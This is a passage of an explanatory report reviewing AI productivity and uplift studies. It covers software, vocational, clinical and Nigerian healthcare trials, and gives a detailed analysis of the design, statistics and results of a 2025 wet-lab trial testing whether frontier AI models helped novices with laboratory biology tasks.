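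The pilot's other main limitation is that it has only one task, making a script run faster. This suits AI well because an agent can try a change, time the script and try again. Deciding which experiment is worth running doesn't provide such quick feedback. The first trial, by contrast, used hundreds of real jobs that developers had chosen themselves, but this freedom of choice later let them keep the most revealing jobs out of the study.

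## Productivity studies paid for by other foundations, 2025 and 2026

Foundations that mainly work on education, jobs or health have also paid for uplift studies, many of which found that AI helped. In January 2026, the non-profit Schmidt Sciences (2026), founded by Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, awarded over $3 million to 19 studies of AI in workplaces. It chose them from more than 300 applicants and gave each up to $200,000. The settings include East African banks and more than 1.2 million businesses across Southeast Asia.

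Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing quantitative social science research* explains that there are too few good field experiments on what happens when workplaces adopt AI. Schmidt Sciences has some interest in AI risk, since it also supports METR, but this programme focuses on labour economics, specifically wages, careers and output.

### IT apprentices under exam conditions

Two German foundations, the Dieter Schwarz Foundation and the Dr. Hans Riegel Foundation, paid for one of the clearest positive results. The first is named after the owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, the second after a long-time head of the sweet maker Haribo, and neither has an obvious connection to the debate about AI risk. *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, by Brosch, Langer and colleagues, tested whether AI lets final-year IT apprentices do tasks that normally go to people with more training. The study included 673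 apprentices at twelve vocational schools. Germany suits the question because its apprenticeship curricula are the same nationwide, so researchers can tell which tasks lie outside them.

METR's second trial had difficulty because developers didn't want to do their own work without AI. The apprentices had much less to give up, since their experiment took about an hour and a half of the school day. According to the plan in AEA RCT Registry's *New Technologies and Productivity* (2025), each apprentice drew a lot for either a computer with ChatGPT or one with no internet access. Everyone first did the same ten-minute task without AI, then had 20 minutes for each of three more tasks, in random order. One came from the curriculum, and the other two required the skills of an early-career software or network engineer.

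Brosch and colleagues measured productivity as the share of the available points that an apprentice earned. AI raised it by 26 to 44 percentage points across the three tasks, and by 26 to 31 points on the two that went beyond the curriculum. These gains are too large to be due to chance. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% confidence interval for a trial this large would be about ±4.5 points.

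The apprentices performed roughly twice as well with AI, which suggests average scores on the advanced tasks of around 30% without it and 60% with it. An apprentice who earns 60% of the points may have written a program that doesn't run, so the averages don't show how many apprentices could complete an engineer's task with AI.

Some of the improvement came from apprentices who would otherwise have handed in nothing. The share who gave a substantive answer increased most with AI on the task the control arm found hardest. Among those who answered, the AI arm still scored higher. This comparison isn't fully random because AI changed who answered, but the additional respondents were probably weaker apprentices, who would have lowered the AI arm's average.

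To check whether the apprentices had earned these points by copying text they didn't understand, Brosch and colleagues took ChatGPT away after each task and asked four questions about the material. The AI group did no worse on these questions, and did better on several tasks. This is good evidence that the apprentices had read and understood what they submitted. The questions came immediately after the task, so they provide little evidence of what the apprentices would remember a month later. In an earlier experiment that Brosch and colleagues cite, school students with an unrestricted AI tutor later did worse in unaided maths exams.

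The main weakness is that the control arm had no internet access. The original plan, in *The Future of Apprenticeships* (Pfeifer, Dörpinghaus and colleagues, 2024), was to let it search online, but the final design ruled this out to match the conditions of the apprentices' own examinations. That suits a test of what apprentices can do unaided, but hardly any IT worker has to work without a search engine. The 26 to 31 points therefore include whatever an ordinary web search would have contributed. METR and the biology trials measured AI's advantage over the internet, which is probably smaller, but this experiment can't show by how much.

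### More code, but not much more software

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied whether faster work on single tasks leads to more finished products. They used records from 718 firms, covering about 700,000 workers between January 2021 and March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking what engineering teams do. Schmidt Sciences' AI at Work programme paid for part of the study, and the other funders were a Harvard programme on inequality and a fellowship from the payments company Stripe.

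The study is observational, because nobody assigned AI to firms at random. Chen and Stratton instead compared firms that adopted it early with firms that adopted it later or not at all. Suppose one firm's developers submit 100 pieces of code a month before it buys an AI tool and 130 afterwards. Over the same months, a firm that hasn't yet bought the tool goes from 200 to 220. Output grew by 30% at the first firm and 10% at the second, so the estimated effect of AI is roughly the difference, 20 percentage points. Chen and Stratton made such comparisons across many firms and adoption dates.

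The method works only if the two firms' output would have grown at the same rate had neither adopted AI. Chen and Stratton argue that this is reasonable because firms take very different amounts of time over security checks, legal approval and pilots, for reasons that have little to do with how fast they are growing. But a firm might hurry its purchase because it has a large project coming up, and the method would then attribute to AI growth that would have happened anyway. Without random assignment, which would rule this out, readers have to judge how likely it is.

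Chen and Stratton found that AI assistants, which suggest code as a developer types, had small effects. Agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests (batches of code submitted for review) by 23%, but the firms did not clearly complete more tasks or projects. The estimates for agents rule out an increase in output of more than 12%, which makes this null result more informative than most.

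Code review seems to be the reason. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for revision. For example, a team might write ten changes a week and have time to review eleven. If AI lets it write thirteen, it can still release only eleven, a gain of 10%. If each change also takes 10% longer to review, the team can review only ten, so writing 30% more changes doesn't increase its output.

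*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers used Microsoft's internal data to see when people started using AI tools, and matched each person with a similar user from a year earlier.

| Study and type of AI tool | Lines of code | Finished output |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton, assistants | +12% (not significant) | No clear change in completed tasks or projects |
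| Chen and Stratton, agents | +30% | No clear change; at most +12% |
| Demirer and colleagues, autocomplete | +228% | +10% software releases |
| Demirer and colleagues, agents working alongside the developer | +741% | +20% software releases |

The percentages differ so much partly because Chen and Stratton averaged over everyone at a firm, including people who hardly used the tool, while Demirer and colleagues followed individuals who had chosen to use it. People may take up a new tool just as they start a burst of work. The matching is meant to correct for that but may not do so fully. Both studies still found that most of the extra code didn't turn into extra software.

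Jellyfish, writing about an earlier version of Chen and Stratton's paper, suggested other possible reasons for the gap. Developers might spend the time they save on testing or on harder problems, or firms might be trying AI on unimportant work first. Chen and Stratton looked for one such change by using machine learning to predict how long each task should take, and found that tasks had not become longer on average. The other suggestions remain conjecture. Jellyfish has a commercial interest in the subject, since its product helps firms find bottlenecks.

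*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. They reached that target after about nine months of use, but each reviewer then had roughly twice as many pull requests to handle. Automated checks took over much of the reviewing, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. The study was not randomized and doesn't show whether the software got worse.

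### Two health studies with Gates money

The Gates Foundation has paid for AI studies in African clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomized controlled trial with 103 clinical officers in Kenya, who treat patients after a three-year diploma. About half had a language model built into their record system. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* names Gates as the trial's funder and the health non-profit PATH as its sponsor. PATH's chief AI officer is one of the paper's authors.

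Experts who reviewed a sample of 2,000 visits judged that clinical officers with AI kept better notes and were more likely to record a suitable diagnosis and treatment plan. The trial found no statistically significant difference in its primary outcome, treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI arm (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control arm (2.0%). After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

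NPR (2026) reported this as a 23% decrease that wasn't statistically significant, which leaves out that the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI. The adjustment is sensible because some clinics had far more patients in one arm than in the other. But the trial offers little evidence of a benefit if the direction of the effect depends on the adjustment. One of the trial's authors told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, because treatment so rarely fails.

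A second study, funded by Gates and the World Bank, suggests that better notes may not mean better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after reading an AI's comments. The workers liked the comments and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. A clinic doctor examined each patient separately and decided on the actual treatment. Academic doctors who later read some of the plans, without knowing which version was which, preferred the ones revised with AI, but the clinic doctors saw little or no improvement.

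The AI led workers to drop some unnecessary laboratory tests for malaria but to add unnecessary ones for anaemia and urinary infections. Workers followed about a third of its recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plans closer to the doctors' plans.

### How these results fit with METR's slowdown

METR found that AI made experienced developers 19% slower in early 2025. This doesn't conflict with the apprentices' gains, but the trials differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which differences matter most.

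Studies have mostly supported the idea that AI helps less skilled people more. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, an experiment supported by public development bodies, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 Argentine adults the same business problem, with or without an AI assistant. AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated people and 0.83 among the more educated. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, which combines three company-run trials covering 4,867 software developers, reports that developers completed 26% more tasks with AI, with larger gains for the less experienced. Exceptions include a large observational study, cited by Cruces and colleagues, in which experienced developers gained most. Skill can explain why METR's developers would benefit less than apprentices, but it doesn't explain why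 they got slower, since the better educated Argentines still gained a great deal.

Familiarity with the work is a less certain explanation because the evidence is mixed. METR's developers lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best, which would fit the idea that AI mainly helps with unfamiliar work. But the apprentices studied by Brosch and colleagues gained more on the task from their curriculum than on the two tasks beyond their training. The two findings may be compatible, since the apprentices had learned that type of task but didn't know the particular program, while METR's developers had worked on theirs for years. This is conjecture, because neither trial randomly gave the same people familiar and unfamiliar code.

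The choice of outcome matters. The Nigerian study shows this most directly, because two groups of doctors judged the same care plans and disagreed about whether AI had improved them. In software, *Vibe Coding* (2026) argues that the 26% gain in the company-run trials and METR's 19% slowdown measure different quantities, since the first counts completed tasks and the second is the time needed for a given task. But the choice of outcome can't fully explain METR's result, because *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that developers also spent 24% more hours in total with AI. It also recalculated the confidence interval for the 19% figure with a method suited to small samples, and the new interval just includes zero. Nobody has scored METR's tasks the way Brosch and colleagues scored theirs, so we don't know whether that would have turned the slowdown into a gain.

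The apprentices also had newer models, including GPT-5, which came out months after METR's developers had done most of their work. Merali's randomized experiments and METR's randomized pilot with two Anthropic models showed that better models help people more on fixed tasks. Demirer and colleagues found the same trend outside the laboratory. The number of code changes that developers saved rose by 40% with autocomplete, and by 180% once they also used the latest agents. Today's models would probably speed up METR's original developers, but the one attempt to repeat the trial lost too many tasks to be conclusive. Newer models also can't fully explain the difference, because GitHub's Copilot trial found a large time saving in 2022 with a much weaker tool.

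## The 2025 wet-lab trial: funding and design

By 2025, AI companies could no longer use written tests to rule out that their models would help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring such a weapon. People with access to Anthropic's Claude 4 models, with safeguards removed, scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of tests at eight AI companies, also found that models soon scored near the maximum on public biology benchmarks, including those written to capture practical laboratory skill.

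Neither the plans nor the benchmark scores showed whether beginners could do the practical work, so researchers had to test beginners in a laboratory.

### Small pilots

In 2024, Anthropic asked eight people to follow some basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and the others with only the internet. It saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude. That left little room for Claude to improve results, so the pilot was weak evidence either way. Anthropic concluded that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people thought, but that finding out would take a larger study.

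Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran another pilot with ten of its own employees, none of whom had worked in a wet lab. It funded the pilot from its own research programme. OpenAI, which had agreed with Los Alamos to develop tests of AI in laboratories (OpenAI, 2024), provided access to ChatGPT. Five of the employees, chosen at random, had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, while the other five had only the internet (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). Participants had about three days to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, and those who failed could try again.

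| | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Finished, and a laboratory test found the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The AI arm did better in every row, but only by one or two people. If ChatGPT made no difference, the AI arm would still lead by at least as much on the first attempt about 26% of the time by chance. Specialists helped people in both arms who got stuck, so the control arm's results don't show what beginners can do with the internet alone.

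Romero-Severson and colleagues thought their task had been too easy for the control arm. They recommended choosing a task that hardly anyone can finish without AI, that is safe even if a beginner makes mistakes, that resembles something an attacker might do, and that has an objective measure of success. They also recommended splitting the task into separate parts, so that someone who fails one part can still attempt the next. Making the task harder helps only up to a point, because a trial can't measure uplift if nobody in either arm finishes the task or if everybody does.

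While preparing the pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos had volunteers use a version of ChatGPT with video and voice. Its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. o1 seemed to avoid this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down. The researchers learned so much from watching volunteers that they advised future researchers to focus on describing how people use AI rather than on statistical significance. They argued that people vary too much, and studies are too small, for formal tests to make sense.

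Observation revealed a problem that a pass rate would not have shown, but it can't show how much more often people succeed with AI. Measuring that requires many participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggested at least 100 people in the AI arm to detect a success that happens 1% of the time. With 100 people, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no successes (0.99^100 = 0.37).

Active Site, a non-profit then called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the much larger trial in 2025. Impala's profile of the organisation, *Panoplia Laboratories Inc*, describes its earlier programme to develop drugs that would protect people's airways for months against a broad range of viruses. The trial took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, partly because they had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks. The pilot work made the tasks look considerably easier for novices than they turned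 out to be, which weakened the trial.

### Who paid and who had a say

In June 2025, shortly before the trial began, the Frontier Model Forum announced that it and Sentinel Bio were funding the work. Hong and colleagues list a third grant, from the Packard Foundation. Packard had already contributed alongside AI companies to the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*). In its announcement of the trial, the Forum doesn't link its grant to that pool. Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring the trial through the Forum.

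Active Site consulted the funders on parts of the design, but the funders had no authority over how it designed or ran the trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on a ten-member advisory board, which included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. The board advised on the design, considered whether publishing the results could be dangerous, and authorised publication.

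The Forum had announced beforehand that the board's review would determine whether and when the results came out. It called the board independent, but the board was only partly so, because representatives of two funders held two of its ten seats and had a voice in that decision. The review was reasonable, since detailed evidence that AI helps beginners make viruses could be useful to people who want to cause harm. The paper appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last laboratory session.

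Staff at all six of the Forum's member companies also helped with the trial's design and operations, according to Hong and colleagues. Some cooperation was probably unavoidable because the trial needed models with their safety filters switched off.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that researchers who evaluate advanced AI have virtually no established standards to follow. Active Site borrowed its standards from medicine. It followed CONSORT, the usual guidelines for reporting clinical trials, obtained approval from an ethics board and a biosafety committee, and registered the trial before participants began.

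Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, because the study was testing whether AI could give people skills they lacked. Half came from biological sciences, so many were new to laboratory work but not to biology, and were probably better prepared than the untrained people described in the 2023 warnings. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study.

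Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, a total of 156 hours. Earlier public laboratory studies had been small, short or both. The longer schedule gave participants time to learn from failed experiments, and they could make as many attempts as they wanted. To keep the hours comparable, Active Site let participants use the study's computers only during sessions and forbade them to study the tasks at home.

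The control arm could use search engines, videos, journals and online textbooks. Active Site blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. It also blocked email and messaging, and people could read discussion forums but not post on them. The AI arm had the same internet access and the same restrictions on contact with other people, so that the models were the only difference between the arms. Neither arm could ask strangers for help, as a beginner outside the trial could. The block on AI seems to have worked reasonably well, as only four of the 76 people in the control arm later reported using AI for the study, all of them occasionally.

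#### Several models, with filters off

The Forum had announced a test of one leading model, but participants in the AI arm could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which at the start included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Active Site chose the models for their scores on relevant biology benchmarks. Participants could switch between models or use several at once, as someone outside the trial might. The arrangement is also efficient because, as METR points out, adding another model is easy once researchers have recruited the participants. With this design, however, the trial can't show how much any single model helps, which a company would want to know when deciding whether to release that model.

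Active Site added GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Participants had little time to use either, so the trial mainly tested models released by June 2025.

Active Site used models without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests or answers. In RAND's study, refusals had made it hard to tell whether a model lacked the relevant knowledge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, notes that testing a model's maximum performance may require special access without safeguards. The trial therefore measured how much the models could help someone who got past the filters, rather than an ordinary customer.

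Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the arrangement a little differently in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, as removing biosecurity safeguards from "some relevant models". The two accounts are compatible because some models had no such filters to remove. Anthropic, for example, had applied its classifiers only to its Claude Opus 4 models.

#### Training in AI but not in biology

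All participants, including those later randomly assigned to the control arm, first received four hours of AI training. They practised writing prompts, checking for false answers and using features such as image analysis. The training was meant to improve elicitation, since a beginner might not know, for example, that a chatbot can examine a photograph of a failed experiment. Most practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought that participants in tests of a model's maximum capability should have AI training or already be familiar with the tools.

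Active Site trained all participants together, so the arms had the same preparation and differed only in their access to AI. It kept the examples general to avoid teaching the laboratory tasks. The training lasted four hours, which is enough to introduce a tool but not to make someone expert in it, so the trial tested people with basic AI skills.

In the laboratory, participants received safety training but no technical instruction. Active Site told them what result to achieve but not how, so they had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. This was supposed to resemble a beginner working without an expert's help, and it avoided the problem at Los Alamos, where specialists had stepped in. Safety officers supervised the participants throughout.

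Participants worked with harmless stand-ins for dangerous materials. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the virus in the trial cannot replicate on its own and is generally simpler to make than influenza. Active Site also kept the tasks separate, so nobody completed the whole process from genetic sequence to virus. These precautions were necessary, but they mean that even a high success rate would not have shown that beginners could make a dangerous virus by themselves. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to set one up and obtain the materials.

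#### Keeping the assessors blind

An independent statistician assigned participants to the two arms using random numbers that a US government agency publishes at fixed times. Active Site had registered in advance which times it would use, so nobody could redraw the assignments until they liked the result.

The scientists who assessed the participants' work did not know who had used AI. Each participant had a pseudonym for everyday use, such as Wise Wolf, and a secret code for labelling samples. Two coordinators who knew the assignments collected the samples and passed them on in batches that included both arms. They had no part in designing the study, judging the samples or analysing the data. Laboratory instruments measured most of the outcomes, so the results depended less on personal judgement than those of earlier studies, in which experts rated written plans.

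### Three tasks and 75 people per arm

The trial had five tasks, three of which Active Site called core tasks.

| Task | Goal | Role in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | Measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately | Warm-up |
| Cell culture | Keep human cells alive over several generations | Core |
| Molecular cloning | Assemble pieces of DNA | Core |
| Virus production | Produce a harmless virus | Core |
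| RNA quantification | Measure the amount of RNA in a sample | Extension |

The primary outcome was whether a participant succeeded at all three core tasks during the eight weeks. Someone trying to build a virus from scratch would need all three skills. Active Site also set an easier milestone for each task, to record partial progress. Participants could work on several tasks in parallel, but normally had to pass the micropipetting milestone first and could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture.

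Requiring all three tasks made the outcome more relevant to the threat but made success much rarer. Active Site used pilot simulations to predict the following success rates.

| Core task | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% |

If success at one task had no connection with success at another, the control arm's rate for all three would be 0.53 × 0.585 × 0.42, or 13%. But people who are good at growing cells will probably also be good at producing a virus in them, so Active Site assumed a correlation of 0.4 between those two tasks. With success rates p and q, the chance of succeeding at both is then

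pq + 0.4 × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

This gives 32.1% for the control arm, and multiplying by the 58.5% for molecular cloning gives 18.8%. The same calculation for the AI arm gives 39.4%. This is a percentage point below the published figure, but the difference has little effect on the number of people needed.

Active Site planned a one-sided test at the usual 5% threshold. It wanted 90% power. If a and b are the expected success rates without and with AI, and m is their average, the number needed in each arm is

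n = [1.645 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 1.282 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (b − a)².

The value 1.645 corresponds to the 5% threshold and 1.282 to the 90% power. With a = 0.188 and b = 0.404, n is 74.6, which rounds up to 75 people per arm, or 150 in all. Active Site aimed for 160 to allow for dropouts, but enrolled 153, 77 in the AI arm and 76 in the control arm.

The trial was therefore large enough to detect a very big effect, an increase of 21.6 percentage points or a risk ratio of 2.15, provided that the predicted success rates were about right. That assumption was fragile because the outcome combined three tasks, so errors in the three predictions could compound. If the true success rate on each of three unrelated tasks were a third lower than predicted, the rate of success on all three would be 70% lower.

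By the same formula, a trial of this size would have only about 37% power if only 5% of the control arm succeeded and AI still multiplied the rate by 2.15. It would need about 375 people per arm to reach 90%. Only about 6% of participants completed all three tasks, so the trial ended up much closer to this case than to the one Active Site had planned for. Active Site did not seek outside forecasts of the results until August 2025, when the sample size was already fixed.

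### Changes before unblinding

Active Site changed several rules after pre-registration, but made all the changes before unblinding, when the analysts learned which arm each participant was in.

| Change | Timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Added an easier micropipetting milestone that let people move on to later tasks | Second day | Few people had passed at first |
| Lowered the amount of DNA required in molecular cloning to a fifth | Before the first samples came in | The supplied equipment could not produce the original amount |
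| Lowered the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth | After the laboratory work ended | Participants had received too little starting material |
| Replaced the planned statistical test with Fisher's exact test | Before unblinding | Too few people had succeeded for the original test to be reliable |

The virus threshold matters most, because it determined who met the primary outcome and Active Site changed it after the laboratory work was over. Active Site set the new threshold at a fifth of the original, based on what its own staff could achieve with the same limited materials. The change applied equally to both arms, and the analysts didn't know which arm it would help, so they could not have chosen it to favour either result. The lower threshold does make success mean somewhat less than Active Site originally intended.

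Active Site had originally planned to use a z-test, which relies on an approximation that works poorly when very few people succeed. It switched to Fisher's exact test, which takes the total number of successes and calculates how likely each split between the two arms would be if AI made no difference. Active Site kept the test one-sided, as it had first registered, and registered the full analysis plan, including the new test, while the analysts were still blind. Fisher's test tends to be conservative in small samples, so the switch made a false claim of uplift less likely but a real effect harder to detect.

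## The 2025 wet-lab trial: results and reanalysis

Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026 that nine of the 153 beginners completed all three core tasks within the eight weeks. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%). The result on the primary outcome was null, whereas the median forecaster surveyed by Parry and colleagues had expected AI to more than double the success rate.

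The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6. The direction of the result also means very little, because there were so few successes. If two more people in the AI arm had succeeded, the risk ratio would have been 1.18.

### How much nine successes can rule out

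Hong and colleagues calculated that, given the control arm's success rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. The control arm had 5 successes and 71 failures, so its odds (successes divided by failures) were 0.07. Doubling them to 0.14 would raise the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%. If AI had made beginners almost twice as likely to succeed, the trial would have missed the effect nearly two times out of three. It had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 17%.

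Even 36% is probably too high an estimate of the trial's power, because it is close to the power of the z-test in the original plan, and the Fisher's exact test that replaced it is stricter. With Fisher's test, the trial would have detected a doubling of the odds only about a quarter of the time. Given five successes in the control arm, the AI arm needed at least 13, about 2.6 times the control arm's rate, for a statistically significant result.

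The result is more informative in percentage points. The difference between the arms is −1.4 points, with an interval from −9.9 to +6.9, and the trial's planners had hoped to detect a rise of 21.6 points. The data are therefore strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make success common among beginners. They are much less informative about whether AI raised a low success rate somewhat. If the control arm's rate is typical, about 66 out of 1,000 similar beginners would succeed without AI, and an effect at the top of the interval would add 69 more.

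In their abstract, Hong and colleagues conclude that AI "did not substantially increase" completion of complex laboratory work. That is fair if "substantially" means by tens of percentage points, but too strong if the concern is how many people could cause harm, since doubling even a low completion rate would double that number.

The trial lost its statistical power on two of the three core tasks because fewer people in the control arm succeeded than the pilot simulations had predicted. Only 18% succeeded at molecular cloning, against a predicted 58.5%, and only 12% at virus production, against a predicted 42%. At cell culture, 55% succeeded, close to the predicted 53%.

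People who succeeded at one hard task also tended to succeed at the others. If success on the tasks had been unrelated, about one person in the control arm would have completed all three, but five did. The design created part of this overlap, because people had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. Ability probably explains some of it too, since participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had nearly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture. The primary outcome therefore depended heavily on how a few very capable beginners happened to be split between the two arms.

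### Results by task

The AI arm had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks.

| Task | AI arm | Control arm | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

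None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest, with a lead of 13.6 points. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least that large about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the lead was 17 points (80% against 62.5%), and that probability was 2.5%. Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks because they considered each task to reflect a separate skill. For a reader who wants protection against false alarms, the 2.5% figure is still only suggestive, because it is a single result from one of two ways of counting participants.

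The AI arm also succeeded at cell culture sooner. Half had done so by about day 31, compared with day 45 in the control arm. Hong and colleagues report an average gap of about six days, but they count people who never succeeded as having taken the whole period, so this figure reflects both faster work and the larger number of people who succeeded. Those who succeeded with AI needed a median of three attempts, compared with four without it. The AI arm also learned micropipetting faster, in a median of two days instead of three. There was no clear difference in speed on the harder tasks.

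The results for separate tasks are harder to interpret than the primary outcome because participants chose what to work on, and some tasks depended on others. For example, 14 people in the AI arm and nine in the control arm succeeded at virus production. But 53 people in the AI arm had first succeeded at cell culture, compared with 42 in the control arm. Among those people, the success rates in virus production were 26% and 21%, so the risk ratio drops from 1.54 to 1.23. Much of the AI arm's apparent lead in virus production may therefore come from its lead in cell culture.

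### Progress short of success

The AI arm also did better on most of the easier milestones. In cell culture, 75% of the AI arm reached the milestone, compared with 65% of the control arm. The rates were 29% and 24% for molecular cloning, and 18% and 9% for RNA quantification. For virus production, both rates were 13%, but the milestone was no longer the easier target after the late reduction in the threshold for success. In the AI arm, 14 people met the definition of success and 10 reached the milestone.

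Hong and colleagues then divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps, beginning with a participant's own report of having started. The completion rate was higher in the AI arm for 21 of them, all but the final step of molecular cloning. (Active Site reports 16 of 17 in its own summary of the trial.) The probability that AI helped people get further, estimated with a statistical model, was between 81% and 96% for each task.

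The figure of 21 out of 22 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If each step were a separate coin toss, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 180,000 trials. But nobody can complete the fifth step of a task without completing the fourth, so an early lead tends to persist. If AI got ten more people to start a task and was no use after that, the AI arm would probably still be ahead at most of the later steps, because more people would be attempting them. The 81% to 96% range is a better guide to the strength of the evidence.

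These results suggest that AI helped more beginners get started and get further, but it is less clear how much that matters. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reached the later steps might have finished with more than eight weeks, but the last steps might have stopped them however long they had.

### The pooled estimate

Success rates were so low that each task alone provided too little data to conclude much, so after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combined all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

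The Bayesian analysis starts with a broad range of effects that AI might have and uses the data to work out how probable each one is. The interval has a 95% probability of containing the true effect, if the model's assumptions are right. The model gives a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all.

The model gets more out of the data by assuming that AI's effects on different tasks are probably similar, though not identical. The observed ratio of 1.54 for virus production rests on only 23 successes, so the model moves it towards the average for all the tasks, and it raises the 0.85 for molecular cloning for the same reason. The model also allows for some participants being more capable than others at everything. For the three core tasks in the primary outcome, it estimates a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The estimate is above 1 even though one fewer person completed all three in the AI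 arm, because the results on the other tasks outweigh that difference.

There are good reasons not to dismiss this analysis as a search for a more impressive finding. Hong and colleagues compared four versions of the model and chose the one that best predicted results it had not been fitted to, a criterion that doesn't favour a large effect. All four versions gave broadly similar pooled estimates, and the code is public.

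The exact figure of 1.42 deserves less trust. A simple average of the five observed risk ratios is 1.25. The model's figure is probably higher because it describes a new task, which could be harder than micropipetting or cell culture. When 78% of people succeed without AI, help can multiply the success rate by at most 1.28, but the ceiling is much higher for a task that few people complete. The estimate therefore depends on which tasks count as typical, and five tasks are too few to predict a sixth with much confidence. An average can also hide the most important differences if AI gives good advice on some tasks and bad advice on others.

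The upper limit of 2.62, the same as for the primary outcome, supports Active Site's conclusion that AI probably did not have a large effect. The same summary gives a best estimate of 0.69 to 2.4 times alongside the primary result but omits that this range comes from the later model. The range from the pre-registered comparison is much wider. On this evidence, AI probably helped beginners a little, most clearly in cell culture, but the trial can't establish whether the help made them more likely to complete the whole sequence.

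### Were the beginners' hands the problem?

The models had scored high on written biology tests, but their effect in the trial was modest at best. One explanation is that the beginners lacked tacit knowledge. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and those in the AI arm still watched a lot of video. Hong and colleagues suggest that seeing someone keep a dish of cells sterile may teach more than reading about it.

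Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the AI arm came to think that AI was helping them less, while those in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped them. The two arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the AI arm seems to have been disappointed with the AI rather than with the work in general. METR's software developers, by contrast, hardly changed their minds after weeks of using AI that slowed them down. Laboratory work may give clearer feedback, since a participant who follows bad advice ends up with a failed sample.

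The results by task fit the tacit-knowledge explanation poorly. Cell culture was supposed to depend on tacit knowledge, because people usually learn it from a mentor. Yet more than half of the control arm succeeded at it without a teacher, and AI appeared to help most with this task. The AI arm did worse than the control arm only in molecular cloning, which involves a lot of planning on a computer.

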